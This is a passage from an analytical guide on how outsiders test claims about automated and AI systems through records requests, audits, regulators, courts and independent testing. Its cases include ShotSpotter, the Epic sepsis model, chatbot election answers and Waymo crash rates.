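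The First-tier Tribunal has also begun to ask for evidence of the risks that authorities cite when they refuse requests. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, asked HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, whether its compliance team used large language models. The authority first admitted that it held relevant information but withheld it under section 31, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, and the regulator, the ICO, sided with it in *HM Revenue and Customs* (2024). Elsbury, who represented himself, won his appeal to the tribunal in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). The tribunal described the supposed risk of fraud as "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" and found that the regulator had given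 too little weight to the benefits of transparency, according to *When Tax Meets Automation*, a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

The victory concerned only whether the tax authority had to admit to holding information, not whether it had to release any, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind later tribunals. A requester can still cite this one against a department that claims a risk of gaming without offering evidence.

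### How records from Champaign produced a success rate

In 2023, Champaign, Illinois, tried out 33 Raven gunshot detectors, which are microphones that listen for gunfire and alert the police. Flock Safety, which also sells licence plate readers, supplied them free for a year. The deputy police chief said Flock had marketed them as 90% accurate at detecting gunshots within 90 feet. The city kept a log of what officers found.

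Reporters obtained six months of that log under the state's records law. CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign’s trial run of gunshot detection program fires blanks* (2023) reported that police had classed five of 64 incidents (8%) as "founded", meaning that a detector had correctly led officers to evidence of gunfire. Police believed fireworks had probably set off the detectors in 21 of the other 59.

The 64 incidents include gunshots that the detectors missed, so the 8% is not quite the system's precision. CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign gunshot detection tech not meeting expectations* (2023) covered an earlier release that separated false alerts from missed gunshots. Between April and mid-July, police logged three correct alerts, 54 false ones and seven missed gunshots, which gives a precision of 5% (three out of 57 alerts). The vendor's 90% was a claim about detecting gunshots, so the fairer test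 is how many known gunshots the system caught, which was three out of ten. Even this may be a little harsh, since the log did not show how many of the seven missed gunshots were within 90 feet.

Each release totals 64 incidents, although the second covers almost three more months, and neither article explains why. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they are so far below 90% that a moderate correction would not change the conclusion.

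The log also recorded whether a member of the public had reported the shots. Someone had reported four of the five confirmed shootings, so in six months the detectors told the police about one confirmed shooting that no caller had reported. The police department recommended that the city stop using the detectors after the trial instead of paying $32,500 a year.

Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, used New York's records law to obtain the police department's internal spreadsheet on ShotSpotter, a rival gunshot detection system from the company SoundThinking. The spreadsheet covered 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024, and police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Confirmation could come from a call from the public, a cartridge case, a wounded person or a video. The department had tracked this rate for nine years without publishing it, and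 renewed its ShotSpotter contract during that time.

The vendor has suggested that low confirmation rates reflect how police respond, not how well the system works. Brooklyn Defender Services, which wants the city to drop the system, replies that rates are low in many other cities. This does not rule out the vendor's explanation, because officers everywhere may struggle to find a few cartridge cases in the dark. Not every unconfirmed alert is false, and the records alone cannot show how many are. City auditors, who had access that no requester would get, have also examined the contract.

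### How one word can decide the answer

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what proportion were upheld. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of the figures he asked for and went on to describe its general work against fraud.

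The answer can be literally true because the Advances Model refers requests to an employee, who approves or declines them, and a separate team investigates fraud. The department had already made this distinction in a reply that Currie and Spring collected, which said that the model flags claims as potentially incorrect and does not flag them for fraud investigation. The department could not have relied on the word "directly" if the question had been how many requests the Advances Model had sent to staff for review, and how many of those staff then declined. It might still have refused to answer, but it would have had to refuse openly.

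The Edinburgh collection has other examples. Two people asked how the department used AI to monitor social media, and it replied that it held no information because it did not do this. In a later reply, it disclosed that a team of staff looks at the social media of people suspected of fraud. The two requesters had asked about AI, so the department did not have to mention the team. In December 2023 another person asked for impact assessments of four new fraud models, and the department replied that the exercise had "not commenced". But by early 2023 it seems to have already released a redacted assessment of one of them, the Living Together Model, to somebody else.

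A request is safest if it uses the deployer's own name for a system, taken from an annual report or a transparency record, and describes what happens to a case without terms such as "AI" or "investigation", which the deployer may define narrowly. An MP can ask for new analysis in a written question, which has a higher cost limit than a freedom-of-information request (34 hours, compared with 24), but there is no appeal against the answer. After a reply like the one to Spencer, anyone can reword the question and send it to the department as a freedom-of-information request, which gives them the right to challenge a refusal.

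### A model request

Good requests ask for records of every stage and of the failures. Feathers (2021), in *Shotspotter data*, asked Chicago police for every alert since 2016, with the time, place, case number and whether police had confirmed the shots. MuckRock's *ShotSpotter Misses* (2024) asked police in Peoria, Illinois, for "documents sufficient to show" all missed gunfire. That phrase is common in American requests and spares an agency from handing over every related email. The draft request below is for the invented British council from the first section, which bought software to flag housing payments that might be wrong.

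> Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, please send me the following information about the software the council uses to select housing payments for checking, covering 1 April 2025 to 30 September 2026, month by month, in a spreadsheet: (1) the number of payments the software assessed and the number it flagged; (2) of the flagged payments, the number staff checked, the number they found to be wrong, and the amount the council stopped or recovered; (3) the same figures for payments staff checked for any other reason, including tip-offs and random samples, also covering the 12 months before the software came into use; (4) the number of wrong payments that the software assessed but did not flag and the council found later; (5) the written definitions or staff guidance for recording a payment as wrong, prevented or saved; (6) any evaluation, pilot report or business case for the software;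 and (7) the parts of the contract that set accuracy or performance targets, and the supplier's reports against them. I am not asking for the rules, weights or data fields the software uses to select payments, or for information about any individual. If the request would exceed the cost limit, please tell me which items you can answer within it. If you withhold anything, please name the exemption for each item and send the rest. Please also tell me which items you do not hold.

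Items 1 and 2 together cover each case from flag to outcome, so the requester can calculate the precision. Item 3 allows a comparison with the old way of working. In the second-to-last paragraph, the requester concedes the strongest part of the gaming argument so that the council can't use it to refuse everything else. If the deployer built the system itself, as the DWP did with the Advances Model, the requester should ask for internal targets in item 7.

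Some authorities will reply that they hold case files but no monthly totals. The requester can then ask for the anonymised columns of the case database, or argue that adding up records the authority already holds does not count as creating new information.

### What requests cannot reach

Freedom-of-information laws don't require a bank, a retailer or an AI developer to answer requests from the public, even about claims it has made for its own systems. It is less clear when these laws cover records held by a vendor. The UK act covers information that a company holds on behalf of a public authority, so a contract that makes the police the owner of the search logs may bring them within the act, while the vendor's own test results stay outside it unless the force received a copy. The British government has promised to extend the act to contractors that provide public services, but mySociety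 was still describing this as a promise in March 2026.

Requesters can sometimes rebuild a vendor's data by requesting records from its customers. Chicago Justice Project's *ShotSpotter Transparency & Research Campaign* set out to send the same request to all 142 American police agencies it had identified as having contracts with ShotSpotter, asking for evaluations and records of false alerts. This requires corresponding with each agency separately, under the laws of many states, to obtain data the company could probably export from one database.

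A request also cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as the officer hours that went into the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition arrests.

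## Getting access through auditors, regulators and courts

Auditors and inspectors can demand files from the agencies they oversee. Regulators can make a company produce the evidence for its advertising claims, and courts can order the parties to a case to hand over documents. An outsider can rarely start any of these processes alone, but can complain to a regulator, press for an audit, and use the published results to write a more specific freedom-of-information request.

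Auditors, regulators and courts differ in what they are allowed access to: a system's outputs, the records about those outputs, the staff, or the system itself.

| Who checks | What they can demand | What the public sees | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| City inspector general (Chicago) | City records, by subpoena if necessary | A report | The city decides whether to act |
| City comptroller (New York) | City agencies' records and interviews with their staff | A report with the agency's reply | Recommendations, which the agency may refuse |
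| National audit office (the Netherlands) | Government bodies' records | A report | Pressure from parliament |
| Researchers approved under EU law | Data from the largest online platforms and search engines | Published research | Action by the European Commission if a company obstructs them |
| Bias auditor of a hiring tool (New York City) | Whatever the employer or vendor supplies | A summary of the results | Fines for an employer that has no audit |
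| Consumer or securities regulator (United States) | The company's evidence for its claims | A complaint and any settlement | Orders, refunds or penalties |
| Court | Documents relevant to the case | Mostly what the parties use in open court | A judgment or a settlement |

### Two audits of one gunshot detector

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detection system, has had more scrutiny of this kind than most policing technology. When its microphones pick up a loud bang, software locates the source by comparing when and from what angle the sound reached each sensor. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

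Chicago agreed in 2018 to pay $33 million for three years of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection service. The city's inspector general is an independent watchdog with subpoena power, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The inspector general's report, *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covered January 2020 to May 2021, when dispatchers sent officers to 50,176 alerts.

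The city's dispatch centre gives each incident an event number. When officers finish, they report an outcome code, which goes into the same record. The investigators found 4,556 alerts whose code pointed to a gun crime, such as reckless discharge of a firearm. That is 9.1% of all the alerts, but 8,346 alerts had no outcome code. Among the 41,830 that had one, the share was 10.9%. The report's summary gives the 9.1% alongside the 41,830, although it is a share of all the alerts.

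The choice of codes also affects the result. The investigators included unlawful possession of a handgun, which does not prove that anyone fired it. They left out 766 alerts that officers had coded as criminal damage to a vehicle or other property, though some of that damage may have been bullet holes. Adding all 766 would raise the share from 10.9% to 12.7%, which would not change the conclusion. A bigger uncertainty is that officers closed 29,480 alerts with a code that means little more than "other police service", which doesn't show how hard they looked.

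The investigators also tried to link alerts to officers' reports of street stops. Event numbers matched for 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, and for 843 of those, officers had written only the last five of the ten digits, so the investigators had to reconstruct the rest. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned the system but had no matching number. In ten of a random sample of 72 of these reports, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area, not a particular alert, to help explain why they stopped someone or how they handled the stop. A count of guns recovered would not include this burden on the people stopped.

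New York's audit came three years later. The city's comptroller, who audits its agencies, had access to police records and interviewed officials at the police department and the company. The *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) used the department's internal tracking report, which lists every alert and what officers found. The department counts an alert as confirmed if there is some evidence of a shooting, such as a cartridge case or a 911 call.

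Over eight months of 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts each month. In total, they confirmed 1,055 shootings from 8,317 alerts, or 12.7%. The auditors did not choose the months at random, and they acknowledged that the results could not be projected to other periods. They picked July 2022 because the vendor had done worst on its contract target that month, and September because it was the latest month available. When both had low confirmation rates, they added January to June 2023. But July and September had the highest rates of the eight months, and the nine years of records that Brooklyn Defender Services obtained show a similar rate of 16.57%, so the choice of months probably did little to make the system look bad.

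For June 2023, the auditors also matched the tracking report by hand to the city's public log of police calls, which shows when officers closed each incident. Officers had spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if two officers attended each one. The figure is approximate because officers sometimes close an incident before or after they leave the scene. The police department had the data to do the same calculation but had not done it.

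### Why an unconfirmed alert need not be false

In June 2023, New York police confirmed 122 of 940 ShotSpotter alerts as gunfire, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and left 771 unconfirmed because they found no evidence either way. From these records alone, we can only tell that the system's precision that month was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was a real shot.

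In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking pointed out that a search may find nothing because the gunman picked up his cartridge cases, witnesses left or refused to talk, or officers arrived late or searched briefly. These are fair explanations for some empty searches. The company also regards the alert itself, with its recording, time and location, as digital evidence of gunfire. But treating the alert as proof of its own accuracy would make the system impossible to test.

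The company also cites an analytics firm, Edgeworth Analytics, which put the false-positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years. New York's officers judged 5% of alerts unfounded in a single month, ten times that rate, and the 5% does not include the 771 alerts they could not resolve. A false-positive rate is only as reliable as the method for identifying false alerts, and finding an empty street does not show that an alert was false.

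New York's police department argued that its tracking report includes only what officers find at the scene, so later detective work may confirm more shootings. The auditors replied that nobody could test this claim, because the department does not record later confirmations. The department also argued that officers' presence deters crime even when they find no evidence, but admitted this effect was difficult to quantify.

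An auditor's press release needs the same checks as a vendor's, because critics have also made claims that their evidence doesn't support. When Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, announced the audit, he said that chasing "car backfires and construction noise does not make us safer", but his auditors had not established that the unconfirmed alerts were backfires. His office's announcement, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), also reported that the police had rejected three of the five recommendations. The audit records that the police disagreed with one, agreed with two and took no clear position on the other two.

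A 911 call can confirm an alert, which may inflate the confirmed count, since a neighbour can mistake a firework for a gunshot just as a microphone can. Police might also have learned about some of the shootings without the system. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 also had a 911 call, so that month's 940 alerts included 33 confirmed shootings that nobody had phoned in. In a similar calculation for Chicago, SoundThinking reported that over the inspector general's 17-month period its alerts had led police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom no 911 caller had reported. If that figure is right, it is a stronger argument for the system than any accuracy rate. It comes from the company's own analysis, which drew partly on public dispatch data, so an outsider could try to reproduce it.

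The police department had claimed that ShotSpotter gets officers to the scene five minutes faster than a 911 call does. That figure came from comparing alerts with emergency calls of many kinds, including robberies. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, the advantage fell to 1 minute 38 seconds. The department objected that a caller may hesitate for minutes before dialling, and the auditors agreed that nobody can measure that delay. In its reply, SoundThinking (2024) disputed both the response-time finding and the low confirmation rate, and accused the auditors of giving too little weight to the police department's expertise.

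### A contract that rewards extra alerts

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and to place each shot within 25 metres. The formula divides the alerts the company sent by the sum of those alerts, the shootings its sensors missed, and the shootings its staff or software wrongly dismissed. False alerts count as alerts sent, so they raise the score.

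For example, in Manhattan in July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts and missed or dismissed 18 shootings, so it scored 95 out of 113, or 84%, and failed. If it had sent another 100 false alerts that month, it would have scored 195 out of 213, or 92%, and passed. There is no evidence that the company did this, and police would eventually object to so many false alerts. But the contract gives the company a reason to send an alert when it is unsure whether a sound was a gunshot.

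SoundThinking faces only a small penalty for missing its target. If it misses the target in a borough in two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. It missed the Manhattan target in eight months of 2022, and the auditors confirmed that the city had deducted credits. The contract's performance standards count missed shootings but not false alarms. SoundThinking later called them "stringent" when it objected to suggestions that the contract had none. A buyer therefore needs to see the formula behind a vendor's claim to meet a 90% or 97% accuracy standard.

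### What the cities did next

The two audits produced similar numbers, but the cities made opposite decisions. Chicago's inspector general made no recommendations, and the city had extended the contract to August 2023 before the report came out. Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the service on 22 September 2024. Police Magazine's *Mayor Ends Chicago's Use of ShotSpotter* (2024) reported that city council members had voted overwhelmingly for an ordinance that would have let them keep the service, and that Johnson vetoed the ordinance.

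Supporters of ShotSpotter had warned that removing its sensors would lead to more deaths. In the first nine months of 2025, homicides fell by about 32% in the areas that had lost the sensors, compared with 28% across the city, according to *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (WTTW News, 2025). Johnson has used such figures to defend his decision. He has also claimed that police now respond faster, citing a University of Chicago study that did not include responses to gunfire. Robert Vargas, who wrote the study, told the council that the predicted catastrophe had not arrived, but that a single before-and-after comparison "cannot carry that weight", according to *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (Gallardo, 2026).

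Chicago is still looking for a system to replace ShotSpotter. The city asked bidders for a system that reports incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. New York's contract measures accuracy without counting false alerts, so how Chicago defines accuracy will matter more than the percentage. On 18 November 2026 the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

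New York's auditors advised the police against renewing the ShotSpotter contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The police replied that six months was too little time for one. In February 2025 the comptroller refused on procedural grounds to register the renewal. Among other flaws, the police and the company, SoundThinking, had added an optional fourth year that procurement rules did not allow, and the police had signed the agreement without the legal approvals that its changed terms required. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit played no part in the decision, because the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. Thirteen days later SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. Detroit's council also voted to renew its ShotSpotter contract,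 by five votes to four, in June 2026 (WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026)).

Judging by these outcomes, an audit can publish figures that the deployer had not calculated, and opponents of a system can then use them. But an audit cannot make a police force buy a system or cancel one.

### An inventory of Dutch government AI

National audit offices can examine a whole government. Britain's National Audit Office reports on the benefit fraud figures that welfare officials publish. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and they listed 433. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had been shut down, leaving at most 125 in everyday use.

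Nobody knew the results of 35% of the systems in use (a little over 40). According to the Court, this was because some organisations had never set goals and so had nothing to compare the results with, while others had goals but did not know whether the system had met them.

The organisations reported that 82 of the 141 abandoned systems (58%) had performed as expected or better, and that they had dropped some of them because they lacked the capacity to develop them further. These are the organisations' own judgements, and teams may remember their abandoned pilots too favourably. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, so a Dutch journalist who relied on the register would not know the names of most of the systems to ask about.

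### Researchers and the largest platforms

Audit offices mostly examine governments. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers seek data from private companies, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher can ask such a company directly for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and view counts.

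To get internal data, a researcher needs approval from the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, often Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

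Research under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures companies take against them. A researcher could therefore use Article 40 to test a platform's claim that its AI removes most hate speech before any user reports it. A claim that AI makes advertising more profitable would not qualify, and the law does not cover police forces, welfare agencies or ordinary employers.

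The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Companies have resisted even the simpler route to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome for researchers to obtain. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

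Some laws require deployers to commission an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

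The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women to interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people selected turn out to be good at the job, which is usually the benefit that vendors advertise, so an employer can comply without any evidence that the tool works.

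The city's enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the responsible department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 problems. The department had received two complaints in two years. The auditors also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and staff directed only three correctly.

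The small number of complaints is more likely to mean that applicants seldom know a tool has assessed them than that few employers break the law. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations by employers that did not disclose their use of AI.

The department accepted most of the recommendations, including written procedures and more proactive reviews, but it may not carry them out. In August 2026 the state comptroller reported that the city had only partly implemented his 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

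### Making the claimant produce the evidence

Outsiders who doubt a company's claim usually have to gather evidence against it, but American advertising law requires the company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. This requirement is called substantiation. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. British advertisers must similarly hold documentary evidence before a campaign begins.

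The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American rule, applied it to AI in November 2024 in a case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals, and advertised that their AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported, citing a school scanner that missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing, and scanners that stopped pupils for carrying laptops and water bottles.

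Evolv settled, agreeing not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners detect and to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts. It paid no fine. The schools had the scanners and a record of their alarms, but not the test evidence behind the advertisements. A regulator could demand that evidence from the company without first proving how many weapons the scanners missed.

In another case, the FTC challenged Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the agency alleged that independent testing had found the software to be right only 53% of the time on general text, which is little better than chance. A settlement required the company to keep evidence for any future claim about effectiveness.

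Securities regulators, by contrast, protect investors and generally have to show that a company misled them about something important. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, which sold an AI voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. Presto also paid no fine. The dispute was over what counts as human help, which an investor could have asked about before buying shares.

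American enforcement against exaggerated AI claims continued after the change of government in January 2025, but the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2025, after the White House had asked agencies to reconsider measures that burden AI, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The Evolv and Workado cases matter more for checking benefit claims because they concerned what the companies had said about their own products, whereas the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with one.

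Substantiation requirements have two large gaps. They apply to sellers, so a vendor must be able to support its figure for arrests, but a police chief who repeats the figure at a press conference need not. Regulators also keep most of the evidence they collect confidential, so an outsider who complains to the FTC may get a claim withdrawn without ever seeing the test results. By contrast, laws that make frontier AI developers publish safety documents require disclosure whether or not anyone has complained.

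### What courts can obtain

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that no regulator has requested. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute, question witnesses under oath, and have its own experts examine data. English courts also order disclosure in many civil claims, but in a judicial review, where a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, the claimant relies mainly on that body's duty to explain its decision candidly.

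Michael Williams, charged with murder in Chicago, asked the court for a hearing on whether the science behind ShotSpotter alerts was sound enough to use as evidence. The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, filed a brief supporting him in May 2021 on behalf of several local nonprofits. Its lawyers had analysed the city's dispatch data from July 2019 to April 2021 and found that 85.6% of police responses to alerts did not lead to a criminal case report. The inspector general found almost the same share using the same kind of data for an overlapping period. Prosecutors dropped the charge in July 2021, so no judge ruled on the science.

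The centre also sued the city, alleging that police had used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. Chicago agreed to settle for $90,000. Because the sum was below $100,000, the city's chief lawyer could approve it without a council vote. A settlement ends the demand for documents and usually leaves the facts undecided. If a case continues, judges often order the parties to keep sensitive records confidential, so a claimant's expert may know that a figure is wrong but be unable to publish the reason.

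The recordings behind ShotSpotter alerts would be among the most useful evidence, because an independent expert could listen to a random sample and judge how many contained gunfire. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University assessed the system's effect on privacy at the company's request. It recommended that the company refuse requests and subpoenas for audio, since the sensors might pick up people's voices. The company says it has adopted the recommendations, but New York's auditors noted that a court might still order it to comply with a subpoena. A judge would have to weigh the privacy of people near the microphones against the defendant's need to test the evidence, and could limit the order to the few seconds around each bang.

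## Measuring the benefit without the deployer's records

Without the operator's records, an outsider can sometimes produce separate evidence. They can run the system on cases whose correct answers they already know, or use the product as a member of the public would and grade the results. Where the law requires companies to report certain events, an outsider can also combine those reports with figures that the companies volunteer. The Atlanta reporters compared claims for the city's cameras with public crime statistics, which can help but don't show what caused a change.

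### Running the system on known cases

Sepsis is a reaction to severe infection that makes organs fail, and patients do better if they get antibiotics quickly. Epic, which supplies electronic medical records software to American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC (area under the curve) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

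In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of that claim in JAMA Internal Medicine. Their hospital used the model, so they had both its scores and the patients' records. They reviewed the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients and found sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. A flagged patient was only about 1.8 times as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the people an alert was most likely to help.

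*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at various hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how it differs from the first). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Criticisms of the current product that rely on the 2021 figures therefore apply to a version Epic has replaced.

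The second version still had low precision and produced many alerts. A high AUC doesn't prevent this, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the condition is. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and that a model catches 16 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 980. Staff would answer 114 alerts to find 16 cases, a precision of 14%.

Tests like these measure accuracy. They can set a rough upper limit on the benefit, as Michigan's 183 patients did, but finding out whether anyone survived because of an alert requires comparing patients treated with and without the system.

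Epic objected at the time that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on. The objection has some merit, since results varied so much between hospitals that no single hospital could represent the rest. But it also casts doubt on the performance range Epic advertised, which a hospital might reasonably have expected to get. A vendor can also fairly dispute the definition of sepsis used in the check. Doctors use several, and a model trained on one will score worse when tested against another.

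The bigger limitation for most outsiders is access. The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic but worked at a hospital that ran its software, and a journalist could not have done the same study. Anyone can test a product that is sold to the public. To check Workado's detector of AI-written text, for example, an outsider only had to collect some texts of known origin and pay for an account.

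### Using the product as the public does

Anyone can use a chatbot, so outsiders can test claims about chatbots directly. OpenAI reported in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that, before the American midterm elections of November 2026, ChatGPT began to use voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. OpenAI described this as helping people find reliable information. To check that claim, a tester needs a list of questions, the correct answers from official sources, and a rule for marking ChatGPT's answers.

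The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of this kind from the consultancy Dewey Square Group, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. By late October the testers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 contested races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

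In the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, gives error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district later than the real ones.

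Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Software companies use this interface to build Claude into their own products, and it does not necessarily include the instructions and election features of the website or app. The nonprofit answered that it got similar results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate. Putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publishing both error counts would settle the matter.

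Companies can dispute outside tests of chatbots by objecting to the choice of model. In 2024, experts judged half of the answers that several models gave to voters' questions to be inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) reported Meta's objection that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers", but pointed out that the public could use Llama 2 through other companies' chatbots.

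A second test in 2026 gives a check on the first. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states in June, in English and Spanish. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, which the researchers had answered in full beforehand from official sources. A language model then looked for mistakes, and seven analysts marked each response. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. OpenAI's model scored 89% and Anthropic's 64%.

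This supports the finding that ChatGPT did better than Claude, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection. De la Fuente and her colleagues also reached both models through developer interfaces, so the two tests could agree and both be wrong. Their 36% for Claude is not the same measure as NPR's one in three, since it includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed.

Some testers have collected chatbot answers without the operator's records. CyberScoop reported that the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT's free version and Google's AI using answers submitted by users in six swing states. The answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county,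 and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

A test like this shows how often the product correctly answers the testers' questions. It can also find failures that an overall average would hide. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The test can't show how many voters the chatbots helped or misled, because only the companies know what people ask. It also doesn't show whether those people would have done better with a search engine.

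Companies can fairly object that the questions were harder than usual. De la Fuente and her colleagues picked their ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn against reading the results as a national average. They also asked each question only once, although a chatbot may answer differently the next time. With 150 English answers per model, chance alone could move a score of 64% by about eight points either way. Products also change quickly. OpenAI announced its new source of voting information on 20 October, so some of the October answers in the NPR story may predate it.

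### Combining reports the law requires with figures the company volunteers

Neither method suits a claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Serious crashes are rare, and no outsider could run a fleet for the millions of miles needed to measure how often they happen. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But it does not require them to report how far the vehicles drove, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

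Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo claims on its website that, over this distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

Waymo's own staff do the comparison, using methods that they and their co-authors have published in peer-reviewed journals. They divide the number of crashes in the federal reports by the company's miles. They calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also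 raise the human injury figure, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

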